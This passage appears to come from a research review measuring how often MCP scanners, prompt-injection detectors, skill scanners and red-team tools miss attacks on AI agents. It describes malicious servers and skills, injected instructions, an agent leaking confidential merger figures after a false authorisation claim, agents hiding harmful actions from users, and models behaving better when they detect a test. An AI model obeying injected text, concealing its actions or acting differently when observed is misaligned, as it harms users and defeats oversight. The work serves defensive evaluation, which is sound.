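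The clearest measurement, from *VIPER-MCP* (2026), concerns accidental vulnerabilities. The paper tested scanners on 130 servers with a known flaw that lets an attacker's input reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, and on 130 others in which two security experts had found no such flaw. Cisco's MCP scanner, with GPT-5.4 as a judge, missed 73.1% of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 24.6% of the others. It based its judgments on descriptions, but many of the flaws were in the code. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes a running server, missed 63.8% and wrongly flagged 43.1%. It often failed to reach the faulty code because it had no information to direct its probes.

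The paper's own scanner, which combines code analysis with attempts to exploit each suspected flaw, missed only 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers (7.7%) and raised no false alarms. But the same scanner had first found 67 of those servers. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses came from the other 63, a miss rate of 16%.

Results for deliberately malicious servers are worse. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 of them, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan, which mainly analyses tool descriptions, detected four, a miss rate of 97%. Mcp-scan also has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, was better at detecting harmful code and launch commands than at detecting misleading text. The experiment included no benign servers, so it didn't measure false-positive rates.

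*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner, run without a model, on recorded sessions involving tampered servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of 1,140 harmless ones. It missed 84.1% of the malicious sessions and was no more likely to flag them than the harmless ones.

### Detectors of injected instructions

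Even with safe skills and servers, an agent may come across hostile instructions in an email, a web page or a product review. This attack is called prompt injection. A common defence is a small classifier that checks everything a tool returns before the agent receives it.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 such detectors using labels that did not depend on anyone's judgment. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed these calls without a language model and recorded the results, which were harmless because the data contained no attacks. He then planted attacks in the data and replayed the same calls, so any result that differed from the clean version contained injected text. He did the same with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, placing the attacks in product names.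 A third test, BIPIA, puts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table gives miss rates for six of the detectors, with each threshold set so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
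| Prismor | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Sheltron | 79.9% | 4.8% | 42.8% |
| Wolf Defender | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data explains the difference, because it includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Those inputs contained none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document.

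Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the texts containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs had the lowest miss rates on both agent tests. The portion of its training data that Liu could check included attacks planted in tool results, but he found no overlap with either test.

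A threshold of 1% is strict, but an agent may read many tool results in one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. It flagged, for example, a confirmation that a password had been updated.

Attacks that asked for an unrelated but harmless task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard missed 7% of those in BIPIA, and every other detector missed at least 61%. All the attacks came from public benchmarks, and an attacker who tailored the wording to a particular detector would probably get more through.

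## Why do studies of the same scanner report such different miss rates?

Cisco's skill-scanner, running on its rules alone, missed 9% of malicious skills in a study by Truong-Le and colleagues, 64% in one by Yang and colleagues, and 94% in one by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026). Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the scanner on *MaliciousSkillBench*, their pool of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills from public collections.

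| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 9% | 63.9% | 93.6% |
| False-positive rate | 55% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Malicious skills tested | 80 | 886 | 7,505 |
| What counted as an alarm | any finding | a finding rated high or critical | a finding rated high or critical |
| What the scanner received | whole skill | whole skill | `SKILL.md` only |
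| Version of the scanner | code snapshot d943c6 | release 2.0.11 | code snapshot 48f5934, with an outdated pattern-matching library |

The 9% miss rate is imprecise because the test had only 80 malicious skills, but the true rate is still unlikely to be above 17%. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap. No study changed one row of the table while keeping the others fixed, but comparing studies can separate some of the causes.

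### What counts as an alarm

skill-scanner gives each finding a severity, from "info" up to "critical", and an evaluator has to decide how severe a finding must be to count. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, tried five thresholds. (This is a different team from Yang and colleagues above.) They ran release 2.0.11 on SkillBench-1650, a public collection of 150 malicious skills written for testing and 1,500 real benign ones.

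| Lowest severity that counts | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Info | 18.0% | 86.5% |
| Low | 52.0% | 18.7% |
| Medium | 52.7% | 17.4% |
| High | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Critical | 95.3% | 0.6% |

Changing only the threshold moved the same scanner's miss rate from 18% to 95% on the same skills. At the lowest threshold, the scanner flagged benign skills slightly more often than malicious ones, so its low miss rate there doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

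The 9% miss rate also comes from the most lenient rule, which counts any finding as a detection. Flagging 55% of all skills at random would miss 45% of the malicious ones. The scanner did much better than that, but by less than the 9% alone suggests. Requiring more findings per skill would not have helped much, because the median number of findings was one for both malicious and benign skills.

Yang, Fu and colleagues distinguish between any alarm and a "block-grade" alarm, which is rated high or critical and is severe enough to stop an installation. ClawVet, another rule-based scanner, flagged 756 of the 1,500 benign skills, 296 of them at block grade. skill-scanner flagged 261 at medium severity or above, but only 19 at block grade. The distinction is useful because a developer loses less time to a warning on a harmless skill than to a blocked installation.

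A severity cutoff has to apply to both misses and false alarms. SkillGate, the detector built by Yang, Fu and colleagues, searches a skill for 530 suspicious patterns and passes it if none match. Otherwise, it sends the text around the matches to GPT-5.4-mini for a verdict. On average over three runs, SkillGate missed 23.1% of the malicious skills and flagged 17 benign ones, about three of them at block grade (high or critical). The team recommends judging a tool by its block-grade false alarms together with its recall, but the 23.1% miss rate counts alarms of every severity as catches. If SkillGate rated some malicious skills as medium, a policy of blocking only high and critical findings would miss more than 23.1%.

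### What the scanner was given to read

Yang and colleagues measured 64% and Wang and colleagues 94%, probably because they scanned different files. The threshold cannot explain the difference, since both counted only high and critical findings.

Yang and colleagues also tested release 2.0.11 on the 150 malicious skills in SkillBench-1650. The scanner missed 53 of them (35%) when high and critical findings counted as alarms. In the SkillGate study it missed 140 (93%). Neither team explains this difference. SkillBench-1650 stores each skill's scripts separately from its main text, and Yang and colleagues rebuilt the scripts as files before scanning. If the SkillGate team scanned only the main text, skill-scanner had much less to match. The false alarm rates fit this explanation, because the scanner flagged 11% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test and 1.3% in the SkillGate study.

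The two studies' miss rates differ even more when skill-scanner uses a language model. It missed 3% of these malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 82% with GPT-5.4-mini, although the 82% figure counts only critical findings.

Wang and colleagues gave every scanner only each skill's `SKILL.md` file, so that they could compare scanners with text classifiers on identical input. Their benchmark, MaliciousSkillBench, includes 2,783 malicious skills from SkillTrustBench, which Yang and colleagues also sampled. When Yang and colleagues scanned whole folders from SkillTrustBench, skill-scanner missed 25% of the malicious skills. In Wang and colleagues' test, it caught only about 480 malicious skills across all of MaliciousSkillBench, so it missed at least 83% of those from SkillTrustBench, even if all 480 came from there.

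NVIDIA's skillspector shows the same pattern. Using rules alone, it missed 19% of the SkillTrustBench sample in one study and at least 91% of that collection in the other, so the mix of skills in the two benchmarks cannot explain the difference. The missing scripts are the most likely reason, though the studies may also have used different versions of the scanners.

A miss rate of 94% is a fair estimate for a hub that scans only `SKILL.md`, but a poor one for a hub that scans the whole folder.

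### Who built the corpus

SkillFortify scans for known attack patterns and checks whether a skill can do more than it declares. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026), who developed the scanner, tested it on SkillFortifyBench, a corpus he had assembled himself. SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills, a miss rate of 7.4%, and raised no false alarms on 270 benign ones.

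On MaliciousSkillBench, SkillFortify missed 43.4% of malicious skills and flagged 45.1% of benign ones. Wang and colleagues counted findings of medium severity or above. Raising the threshold to high changed each rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the threshold does not explain these error rates.

MaliciousSkillBench includes 180 skills from Bhardwaj's corpus, so the tool's results on them can be compared with its results on skills from other sources. The counts below are calculated from the rates Wang and colleagues published for a test set of three collections.

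| Collection | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortifyBench | 3 of 90 (3%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| SkillHarm and ATR Skill Security | 624 of 749 (83%) | 272 of 455 (60%) |

Another team that ran the tool reproduced Bhardwaj's good result only on Bhardwaj's own corpus. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not prove the tool memorised its test skills. When one developer writes both the rules and the test, both can easily cover the same attacks and will omit the same ones.

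The three collections in the table make up the most demanding part of MaliciousSkillBench. A detector that learns from examples needs one set of skills for training and another for testing, and Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark in several ways:

- The random split puts 20% of the skills in the test set, whatever their origin.
- The template split first sorts the malicious skills into 4,588 families with similar structure, then keeps each family entirely in training or entirely in testing.
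- The source split trains on other collections and holds back SkillHarm, ATR Skill Security and SkillFortifyBench for the test.

The team then trained a simple classifier that relies on which words and pairs of words a skill contains.

| Split | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53 of 1,501 (3.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) |
| Template | 81 of 1,501 (5.4%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) |
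| Source | 37 of 839 (4.4%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) |

The classifier called most skills from unfamiliar sources malicious, including the benign ones, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it coped well with those sources. For example, it passed a harmless skill for a Wix command-line tool in the random split but flagged the same text after training without that skill's source.

Traces of the planting method, like the constants that revealed LAVA-M's bugs, could produce this kind of result. Wang and colleagues found such traces in 1,771 skills. The traces included stock headings and a standard line telling the agent not to explain a step to the user. Even with these traces removed before training, the false-positive rate on the held-out sources was still 62.4%, so the classifier must have relied on other differences between collections.

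The source split has its own weakness, because SkillHarm supplies 87% of the malicious skills and no benign ones, while ATR supplies 83% of the benign skills and only 21 malicious ones. The miss rate therefore mostly reflects performance on SkillHarm, and the false-positive rate mostly reflects performance on ATR. The style of one collection could make a detector look good or bad on either measure.

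### Whether the labels are right

MalWild, one of the natural collections, contains 157 skills that earlier researchers found on public hubs and labelled malicious after human review and trial runs. Yang and colleagues reviewed them again and confirmed only 95 as malicious, reclassified 34 as benign, and left out the other 28 as unclear or merely risky. Wang and colleagues accepted all 157 as malicious.

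The studies disagree partly because their definitions of a malicious skill differ. Yang and colleagues called a skill malicious only if somebody had designed it to compromise its user, so a carelessly written skill that exposes a password would not count.

Relabeling skills can change a miss rate substantially. Using only its rules, skillspector flagged 91 of the 95 skills confirmed as malicious and four of the 34 that Yang and colleagues considered benign. Under these new labels, it missed 4% of malicious skills. Under the original labels, which counted all 129 as malicious, the same verdicts would give a miss rate of 26%.

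Wrong labels explain much less of the overall differences between studies. MalWild makes up only about 2% of the malicious skills in MaliciousSkillBench. Yang and colleagues traced 65 of the apparent misses they examined (2%) to labelling errors. All 65 came from six skills that different scanners and models had passed.

Sometimes a label is correct but describes something other than the skill. Wang and colleagues found four identical copies of a spreadsheet skill in the same source, two labeled malicious and two labeled benign. The source tests agents in staged scenarios, and the labels may have described the scenarios around the skill. A scanner that reads only the skill cannot match all four labels. The team removed this skill and 33 others with conflicting labels.

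Benign labels can also be unreliable. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 300 benign skills, but 200 of them came from a curated public list and had no independent security review. Some of the 33 skill-scanner alarms they counted as false may therefore have been correct.

### Planted and natural skills

Yang and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 63.9% for skill-scanner across seven collections, but few of the individual rates were close to that average. The table gives miss rates for skill-scanner and two other scanners.

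| Collection | Origin | skill-scanner, rules | skillspector, rules | AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | natural | 96.8% | 4.2% | 90.5% |
| MalSkillBench, hub skills | natural | 77.0% | 58.8% | 20.9% |
| MalSkillBench, generated skills | planted | 55.3% | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| OASB | planted | 92.5% | 88.2% | 3.2% |
| SkillBench-1650 | planted | 35.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| SkillTrustBench | planted | 25.3% | 19.3% | 6.7% |
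| Skill-Inject | planted | 100.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% |

skill-scanner's rules missed 85% of the natural malicious skills and 56% of the planted ones. An evaluator could therefore have reported almost any miss rate from 25% to 100% by choosing a different collection.

Across all the scanners, scores tended to be lower and more varied on natural skills. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because the designers of a planted collection follow a fixed set of attack patterns, so its skills resemble one another, whereas many independent authors wrote the natural ones. Scores dropped most for scanners that use a model. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 missed 86 of the 95 malicious skills in MalWild but no more than 18% of those in any planted collection.

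Natural skills are sometimes easier to catch than planted ones, though. skillspector's rules missed 37% of the natural skills and 52% of the planted ones. The rate for natural skills was lower mainly because the rules caught nearly everything in MalWild. Rules do well when the attacks match them. OASB's attacks are written in plain English, which is why both sets of rules did so badly on them while AI-Infra-Guard missed only 3%.

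Collections of planted attacks can also contain less variety than their size suggests. The 100 malicious skills from Skill-Inject come from 36 injected instructions placed in 20 ordinary skills. If a scanner has no rule for one of those instructions, that single gap may count as several misses.

The same comparison is impossible for nearly half of the malicious records that went into MaliciousSkillBench. They come from MalSkillBench, which mixes natural and generated skills, and Wang and colleagues found no reliable label showing which kind each skill is.

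### Chance

A scanner that relies only on rules should give the same verdict every time, so random variation does not contribute to the disagreement about Cisco's rules. Random variation matters a great deal for scanners that use a language model. To measure it, Yang and colleagues ran four such scanners with Qwen3.6 three times each on the same skills, with the same settings.

On MalWild, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict at least once for 64.3% of the skills, and its F1 score varied noticeably, with a standard deviation of 0.061. F1 combines recall and precision and runs from 0 to 1. On the hub skills from MalSkillBench, skillspector changed its verdict for 42.2%, but its F1 stayed close to 0.617, with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the instability was harder to see from the score.

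A scanner's miss rate can stay the same between runs even when its verdicts on individual skills change, because the changes can cancel out. If it misses 30 of 100 malicious skills today and a different 30 tomorrow, its miss rate is 30% on both days. If misses were independent from run to run, a hub could cut the miss rate from 30% to 2.7% by scanning each skill three times and blocking it after any alarm. Repeated scans would catch no more malicious skills if the scanner missed the same ones every time. They would also add false alarms, and an attacker could exploit the same randomness by resubmitting a skill until it passed.

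skill-scanner was steadier. With Qwen3.6 it changed its verdict on 16.3% of MalWild and on 1.2% to 6.3% of the other collections.

A model can also change between runs without the evaluator's knowledge. SkillGate flagged 7, 24 and 20 benign skills in its three runs, and it flagged only about seven skills every time. Yang, Fu and colleagues spread these runs over three weeks and warn that OpenAI may have updated GPT-5.4-mini during that time.

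### What a miss rate has to state

Two miss rates are comparable only if a reader can check that they measure the same thing. A published figure should therefore come with:

- the scanner's version and mode, and the exact model if it uses one
- the files it received, including whether it had the scripts
- the lowest severity that counted as an alarm, with the false-positive rate at that same severity
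- the origin of the skills, with separate results for each collection and for natural and planted skills
- the definition of "malicious", and who checked the labels
- any part the scanner's developers had in building the corpus
- the number of runs, the share of verdicts that changed, and how failed scans counted

In published data from one run of skill-scanner release 2.0.11, the scanner missed 206 of 243 natural malicious skills (85%) and 360 of 643 planted ones (56%). It flagged 71 of 591 benign skills (12%). The run scanned whole skill folders, used rules alone, and counted only high and critical findings. Yang and colleagues checked the labels of the natural skills by hand and kept the original designers' labels for the planted ones.

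## How much do red-team tools miss?

A red-team tool can miss a weakness because none of its attacks work or because its judge marks a successful attack as a failure. A limited search found no study that ran a red-team tool on a set of agents with planted weaknesses and counted how many it reported. The evidence on misses is indirect and comes from comparing the tools' results with those of stronger attackers and from checking their judges' decisions by hand.

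### How the tools work

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes these tools as collections of attacks, each paired with a judge. The attack is either a fixed list of prompts or a language model that writes new prompts during the test. Judges that follow fixed rules search the reply for certain words or patterns.

NVIDIA's garak mostly sends fixed prompts and judges the replies by fixed rules. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) used garak to compare six models, running 35 types of attack and sampling each three times per model. Microsoft's PyRIT uses language models both to write prompts and to judge replies. In its multi-turn mode, one model writes a message, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Promptfoo users write a configuration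 file that specifies the target, the kinds of failure to test for and the strategy for delivering attacks.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two complete Promptfoo attacks on open-source agent applications. In Clawith, a workplace system, Promptfoo used an ordinary group member's account to try to obtain figures from a confidential merger memo. The assistant refused the first three messages, accepted a false claim of authorisation in the fourth and disclosed the figures in response to the fifth. The test allowed only five messages, and with a limit of four it would have found no leak.

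Promptfoo also sent ten messages to Letta Code, a coding agent, but never obtained the target secret key. The agent might have resisted any such attempt, or a different opening might have worked.

Red-team tools can report very different attack success rates for the same model. Brokman and colleagues ran four of them against GPT-4o with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules. The success rate, as scored by each tool's own judge, was 55% for garak, 49% for Meta's CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 8% for Giskard. The tools differed in both their prompts and their judges, so these figures don't show which caused the gap.

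### The chance of missing a weakness

Suppose an agent has a weakness that an attack exploits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the judge recognises a successful attack with probability *s*, which is the judge's recall. One attempt then leads to a report with probability *ps* and to no report with probability 1 − *ps*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all lead to nothing is:

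chance of a miss = (1 − ps)ⁿ

In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025, participants tried to make agents break their own rules. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports roughly one violation in every 25 chats, which suggests a value of about 4% for *p*.

| Attempts | Chance of a miss, perfect judge | Chance of a miss, judge with 70% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 92% |
| 25 | 36% | 49% |
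| 100 | 1.7% | 5.8% |

The quality of the judge hardly matters with three attempts because the attack usually fails anyway, but with 100 attempts the weaker judge more than triples the chance of a miss.

The success rate also varies greatly between models. In Krishna and colleagues' study, one automated attack succeeded 3.7% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% on DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step. With a perfect judge, a tester would need two attempts for a better than 95% chance of catching the weakness in R1, and 80 attempts for the same chance with V3. The study's rates for this attack are all multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7% was probably one success in 27 replies. If 3.7% was the true rate, another 27 attempts would produce no successes 36% of the time.

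### Why extra attempts help less than the formula predicts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, describes attacks that tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. The attacks worked much better on some tasks than on others, and repeating an attack helps little on a task where it almost never works. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have been enough for practically every task.

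Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what this variation does to the formula. They assume that the chance of success differs from target to target and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of targets still unbroken after many attempts is then roughly:

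Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × n^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The important part is n^(−α), which shrinks much more slowly than (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes a perfect judge and uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, from one of the paper's simulations. These values give an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt.

| Attempts | Missed if every target has a 9.1% chance | Missed if the chance varies |
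|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 11% |

An evaluator who made 100 attempts would miss a quarter of the problems, although the simple formula with the average rate predicts that they would find almost all of them.

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasting method on chat models, not agents, with 159 harmful requests. An attack that randomly changes the text of a request succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts each. Their method predicted 89.4%. A simpler forecast, based on each request's success rate in 100 attempts, predicted only 77.2%. It assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, which was often wrong. The random-change attack also started behind a rival method but overtook it by the 15th attempt, so comparing tools on single attempts can favour the one that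 finds less over many attempts.

Papers differ in how they combine repeated attempts into a success rate. Feng and colleagues count a target as broken if any attempt works, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt does. For an attack that works half the time, five attempts give a success rate of 97% by the first rule and 3% by the second. The first rule suits a search for weaknesses, because one success is enough to show that a weakness exists.

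Attempts are also linked if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose it recognises half of the attempts as tests and the attack always fails on those. The success rate falls from 4% to 2%, and the chance of a miss after 100 attempts rises from 1.7% to 13%. If something in the prompts or the staged environment always reveals the test, the tool will find nothing however many attempts it makes, and the weakness will appear only in real use. Testing inside real applications, as Zhou and colleagues do, should remove some of these clues, although they still replace some outside services with simulations.

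### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Gray Swan's 2025 contest is the largest source of evidence on what determined people can find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, slightly below Zou's one in 25 (4%). The success rate per user session was 12.7%. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario.

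The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attempt per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced them in nearly all scenarios for most models. A fixed set of attacks can therefore work well while it is new.

Older attack sets do much worse. The table compares fixed attacks with attacks that people or programs developed for the test. The first row comes from CAISI, the next two from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), and the rest from *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

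| Target | Test | Success, fixed attacks | Success, newly developed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AgentDojo | 11% | 81% |
| Agents with either of two prompt-based defences | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Agent trained to resist injected instructions | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Claude Code | AgentHazard | 65% | 77% |
| Claude Code | AgentDyn | 11% | 25% |
| Claude Code | DTap | 49% | 48% |
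| Codex | AgentHazard | 55% | 75% |
| Codex | AgentDyn | 5% | 20% |
| Codex | DTap | 37% | 37% |

These figures give a rough miss rate. The best fixed attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked in 11% of cases, so it must have failed in at least 70 of every 81 cases where the new attack succeeded. It therefore missed at least 86% of the proven weaknesses. For the agent trained to resist injected instructions, the same calculation gives at least 98%. Repeating the fixed attacks would probably have caught some of the weaknesses they missed.

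Automated search also misses weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with those of their own search program on a selection of scenarios. Together, the participants broke every scenario, while the program broke 69%, so it missed 31% of the weaknesses that people had found. Few companies could recruit hundreds of people to test each new version of an agent, and even this comparison doesn't count weaknesses that both the people and the program missed.

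The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the success rate. MELON is a defence that runs the agent twice to detect injected instructions. The search program succeeded against it 76% of the time when given no details of how MELON works, and 95% of the time when given full details.

Mao and colleagues found that newly developed attacks were not always better than published ones. They ran Claude Code and Codex with three Chinese models, used each method to develop attacks on one set of tasks, then tested it on new tasks with one attempt per task. Their own method clearly beat the published attacks on two benchmarks but not on DTap, where the five other search methods all did worse than the published attacks. A tool that generates its own attacks may therefore miss more than one that uses a good fixed list.

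They also point out that a stored attack can stop working after an update either because the developers fixed the weakness or because the attack no longer fits. Their tool therefore records why each attack worked and what condition it needed, so that a tester can check the condition separately. Repairing those conditions reduced the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41 percentage points.

### Safer models need more attempts

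A later Gray Swan contest required participants to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). All 13 models failed at least once, but the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If attempts were independent and the judge perfect, a tool with these success rates would need 34 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 598 for the one in Claude Opus 4.5. With 100 attempts, it would miss the weakness in Claude 61% of the time and the one in Gemini almost never. A tool that makes the same number of attempts as models improve will therefore miss a growing share of the weaknesses that remain.

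How much a tool misses also depends on which attacks it uses. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A tool that relies on attacks developed against older or weaker models is therefore likely to find few vulnerabilities in a strong one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests partly because people can look for new attacks on models that already resist the known ones.

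Even a contest this large does not give a complete list of weaknesses. Dziemian reports that successes continued at a roughly constant rate. Some may have been the same trick in new words, so the steady rate doesn't prove that participants kept finding new weaknesses, but it gives no reason to think they had run out of them. Gray Swan went on repeating the contest until at least August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

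The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-teaming results can also depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

### Successful attacks that the judge rejects

Brokman and colleagues checked the judges in the four tools they studied against more than 1,000 replies they had labelled by hand. All four tools made notable errors. Garak did worst, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, and PyRIT's language-model judges were the most reliable. They tested 2024 versions, which the developers have since updated.

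Some of the errors were simple. One Giskard rule counted the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to produce unethical content. A garak rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. A language-model judge identified harmful information in a reply but still passed it because the reply also included a refusal. Skill scanners made a similar mistake when they identified an attack but let the skill through.

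Errors like these recur, so the miss rate is higher than the formula suggests. If a judge always recognises 70% of weaknesses and never recognises the other 30%, the tool misses 31% of weaknesses after 100 attempts at a 4% success rate. It would miss 5.8% if the judge had the same 70% recall but made its errors at random.

More attempts also increase false alarms. When every reply is harmless, a judge that wrongly reports a successful attack in 1% of replies will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of tests with 100 attempts. Someone then has to review the reports, or the developer has to make the judge stricter and accept more misses.

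Judges can disagree about whether the same attack succeeded. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the random-change attack broke Llama-3.1-8B on 97.6% of requests according to one judge and 88.0% according to another. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate. Nasr and colleagues warn that judge models can be fooled, so a program searching for attacks may find flaws in the judge instead of the target. They checked their successful attacks by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover successes that the judge rejected.

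The 2025 contest partly addressed that problem by letting participants appeal an automated judge's decisions to human experts. Because they were competing for a prize, participants had good reason to challenge a wrong rejection but little reason to report a wrong acceptance. An automated tool has no participants to appeal wrong rejections.

Judging an agent is harder than judging a chat reply because the harm lies in what the agent does. An agent may claim to have sent a file without doing so, or send it and not mention it. In the later contest, every successful attack was hidden from the user, so a judge that saw only the agent's final reply would probably have missed most of them. Zhou and colleagues instead check the application's records. In the Clawith test, a program searched the agents' messages, files and group replies for the memo's three confidential figures and found them all.

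### Targets with known weaknesses

GreyZone comes closest to a fair test of the tools themselves. It has ten real applications and 46 scenarios, each with a rule that the agent must not break, a limit on what the attacker can do and a program that checks whether the attack worked. Zhou and colleagues have connected it to Promptfoo, PyRIT, DeepTeam and Dreadnode's tool, and they record each tool's own verdict separately from the program's. An evaluator could therefore measure a tool's failed attacks separately from its wrong verdicts.

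So far they have published only the two Promptfoo runs, one successful and one not, which are too few to estimate a miss rate. The scenarios also lack proof that each agent can be broken. If a tool failed in 30 of the 46 scenarios, some of those agents might be secure against the attacks allowed. An evaluator would first need at least one recorded successful attack for each scenario, like the triggering inputs that came with LAVA's bugs, and the Clawith run already provides one.

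*AgentXploit* (2026) presents a benchmark of 72 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 12 agent projects, each in a working copy of the vulnerable version. The tool under test receives the source code but no details of the vulnerability, and a separate program checks whether its attack works. A miss rate on this benchmark would be the share of these known vulnerabilities that the tool failed to exploit. It would be less informative about garak or Promptfoo, which usually attack an agent through its messages without reading its code. The training data of a recent language model might also include descriptions of these vulnerabilities, which could lower the miss rate of a tool built on that model.

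## Would a safety test suite notice if the agent became unsafe?

Developers often rerun a fixed suite of tests after each change to an agent and treat a steady score as a sign that the change did no harm. This makes sense only if the score would have fallen had the change made the agent unsafe. Evaluators can check this with mutation analysis, which researchers have used on fuzzers. An evaluator alters one part of a working agent, runs the suite on both versions and compares the results. The mutation score is the share of altered agents that the suite detects.

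### What to alter, and what counts as detection

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, lists alterations to four parts of an agent:

- Prompt: replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
- Tools: remove a tool, change the order in which the agent sees them or make a description misleading.
- Model: swap in a different model or an older version.
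- Context: shorten the material the agent has to read, reorder it or add irrelevant documents.

Some of these alterations, such as replacing one word with a synonym, should not change how a good agent behaves, so a suite that detects no change is right. Deleting an instruction to check a customer's identity, however, introduces a real fault.

In ordinary software, one failing test is enough to detect an alteration, because the original program passes that test every time. An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so an unaltered agent can also fail. If it passes each of 20 tests 90% of the time, at least one test will fail in 88% of runs of the suite. Counting any failure as a detection would therefore give the suite a high mutation score even if it could not detect any alterations.

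Bhardwaj instead compares repeated runs of both versions of the agent. An altered agent counts as detected if the verdict on some test changes, if its pass rate differs by at least a set amount and the difference is statistically significant, or if another feature of its behaviour shifts significantly. Each verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. If the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval starts just above 85%, so the agent passes.

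The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the fall. For a pass rate that falls from *p* to *q*, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the approximate formula is:

runs of each version = 8.56 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Fall in pass rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 19 |
| 90% to 80% | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 746 |

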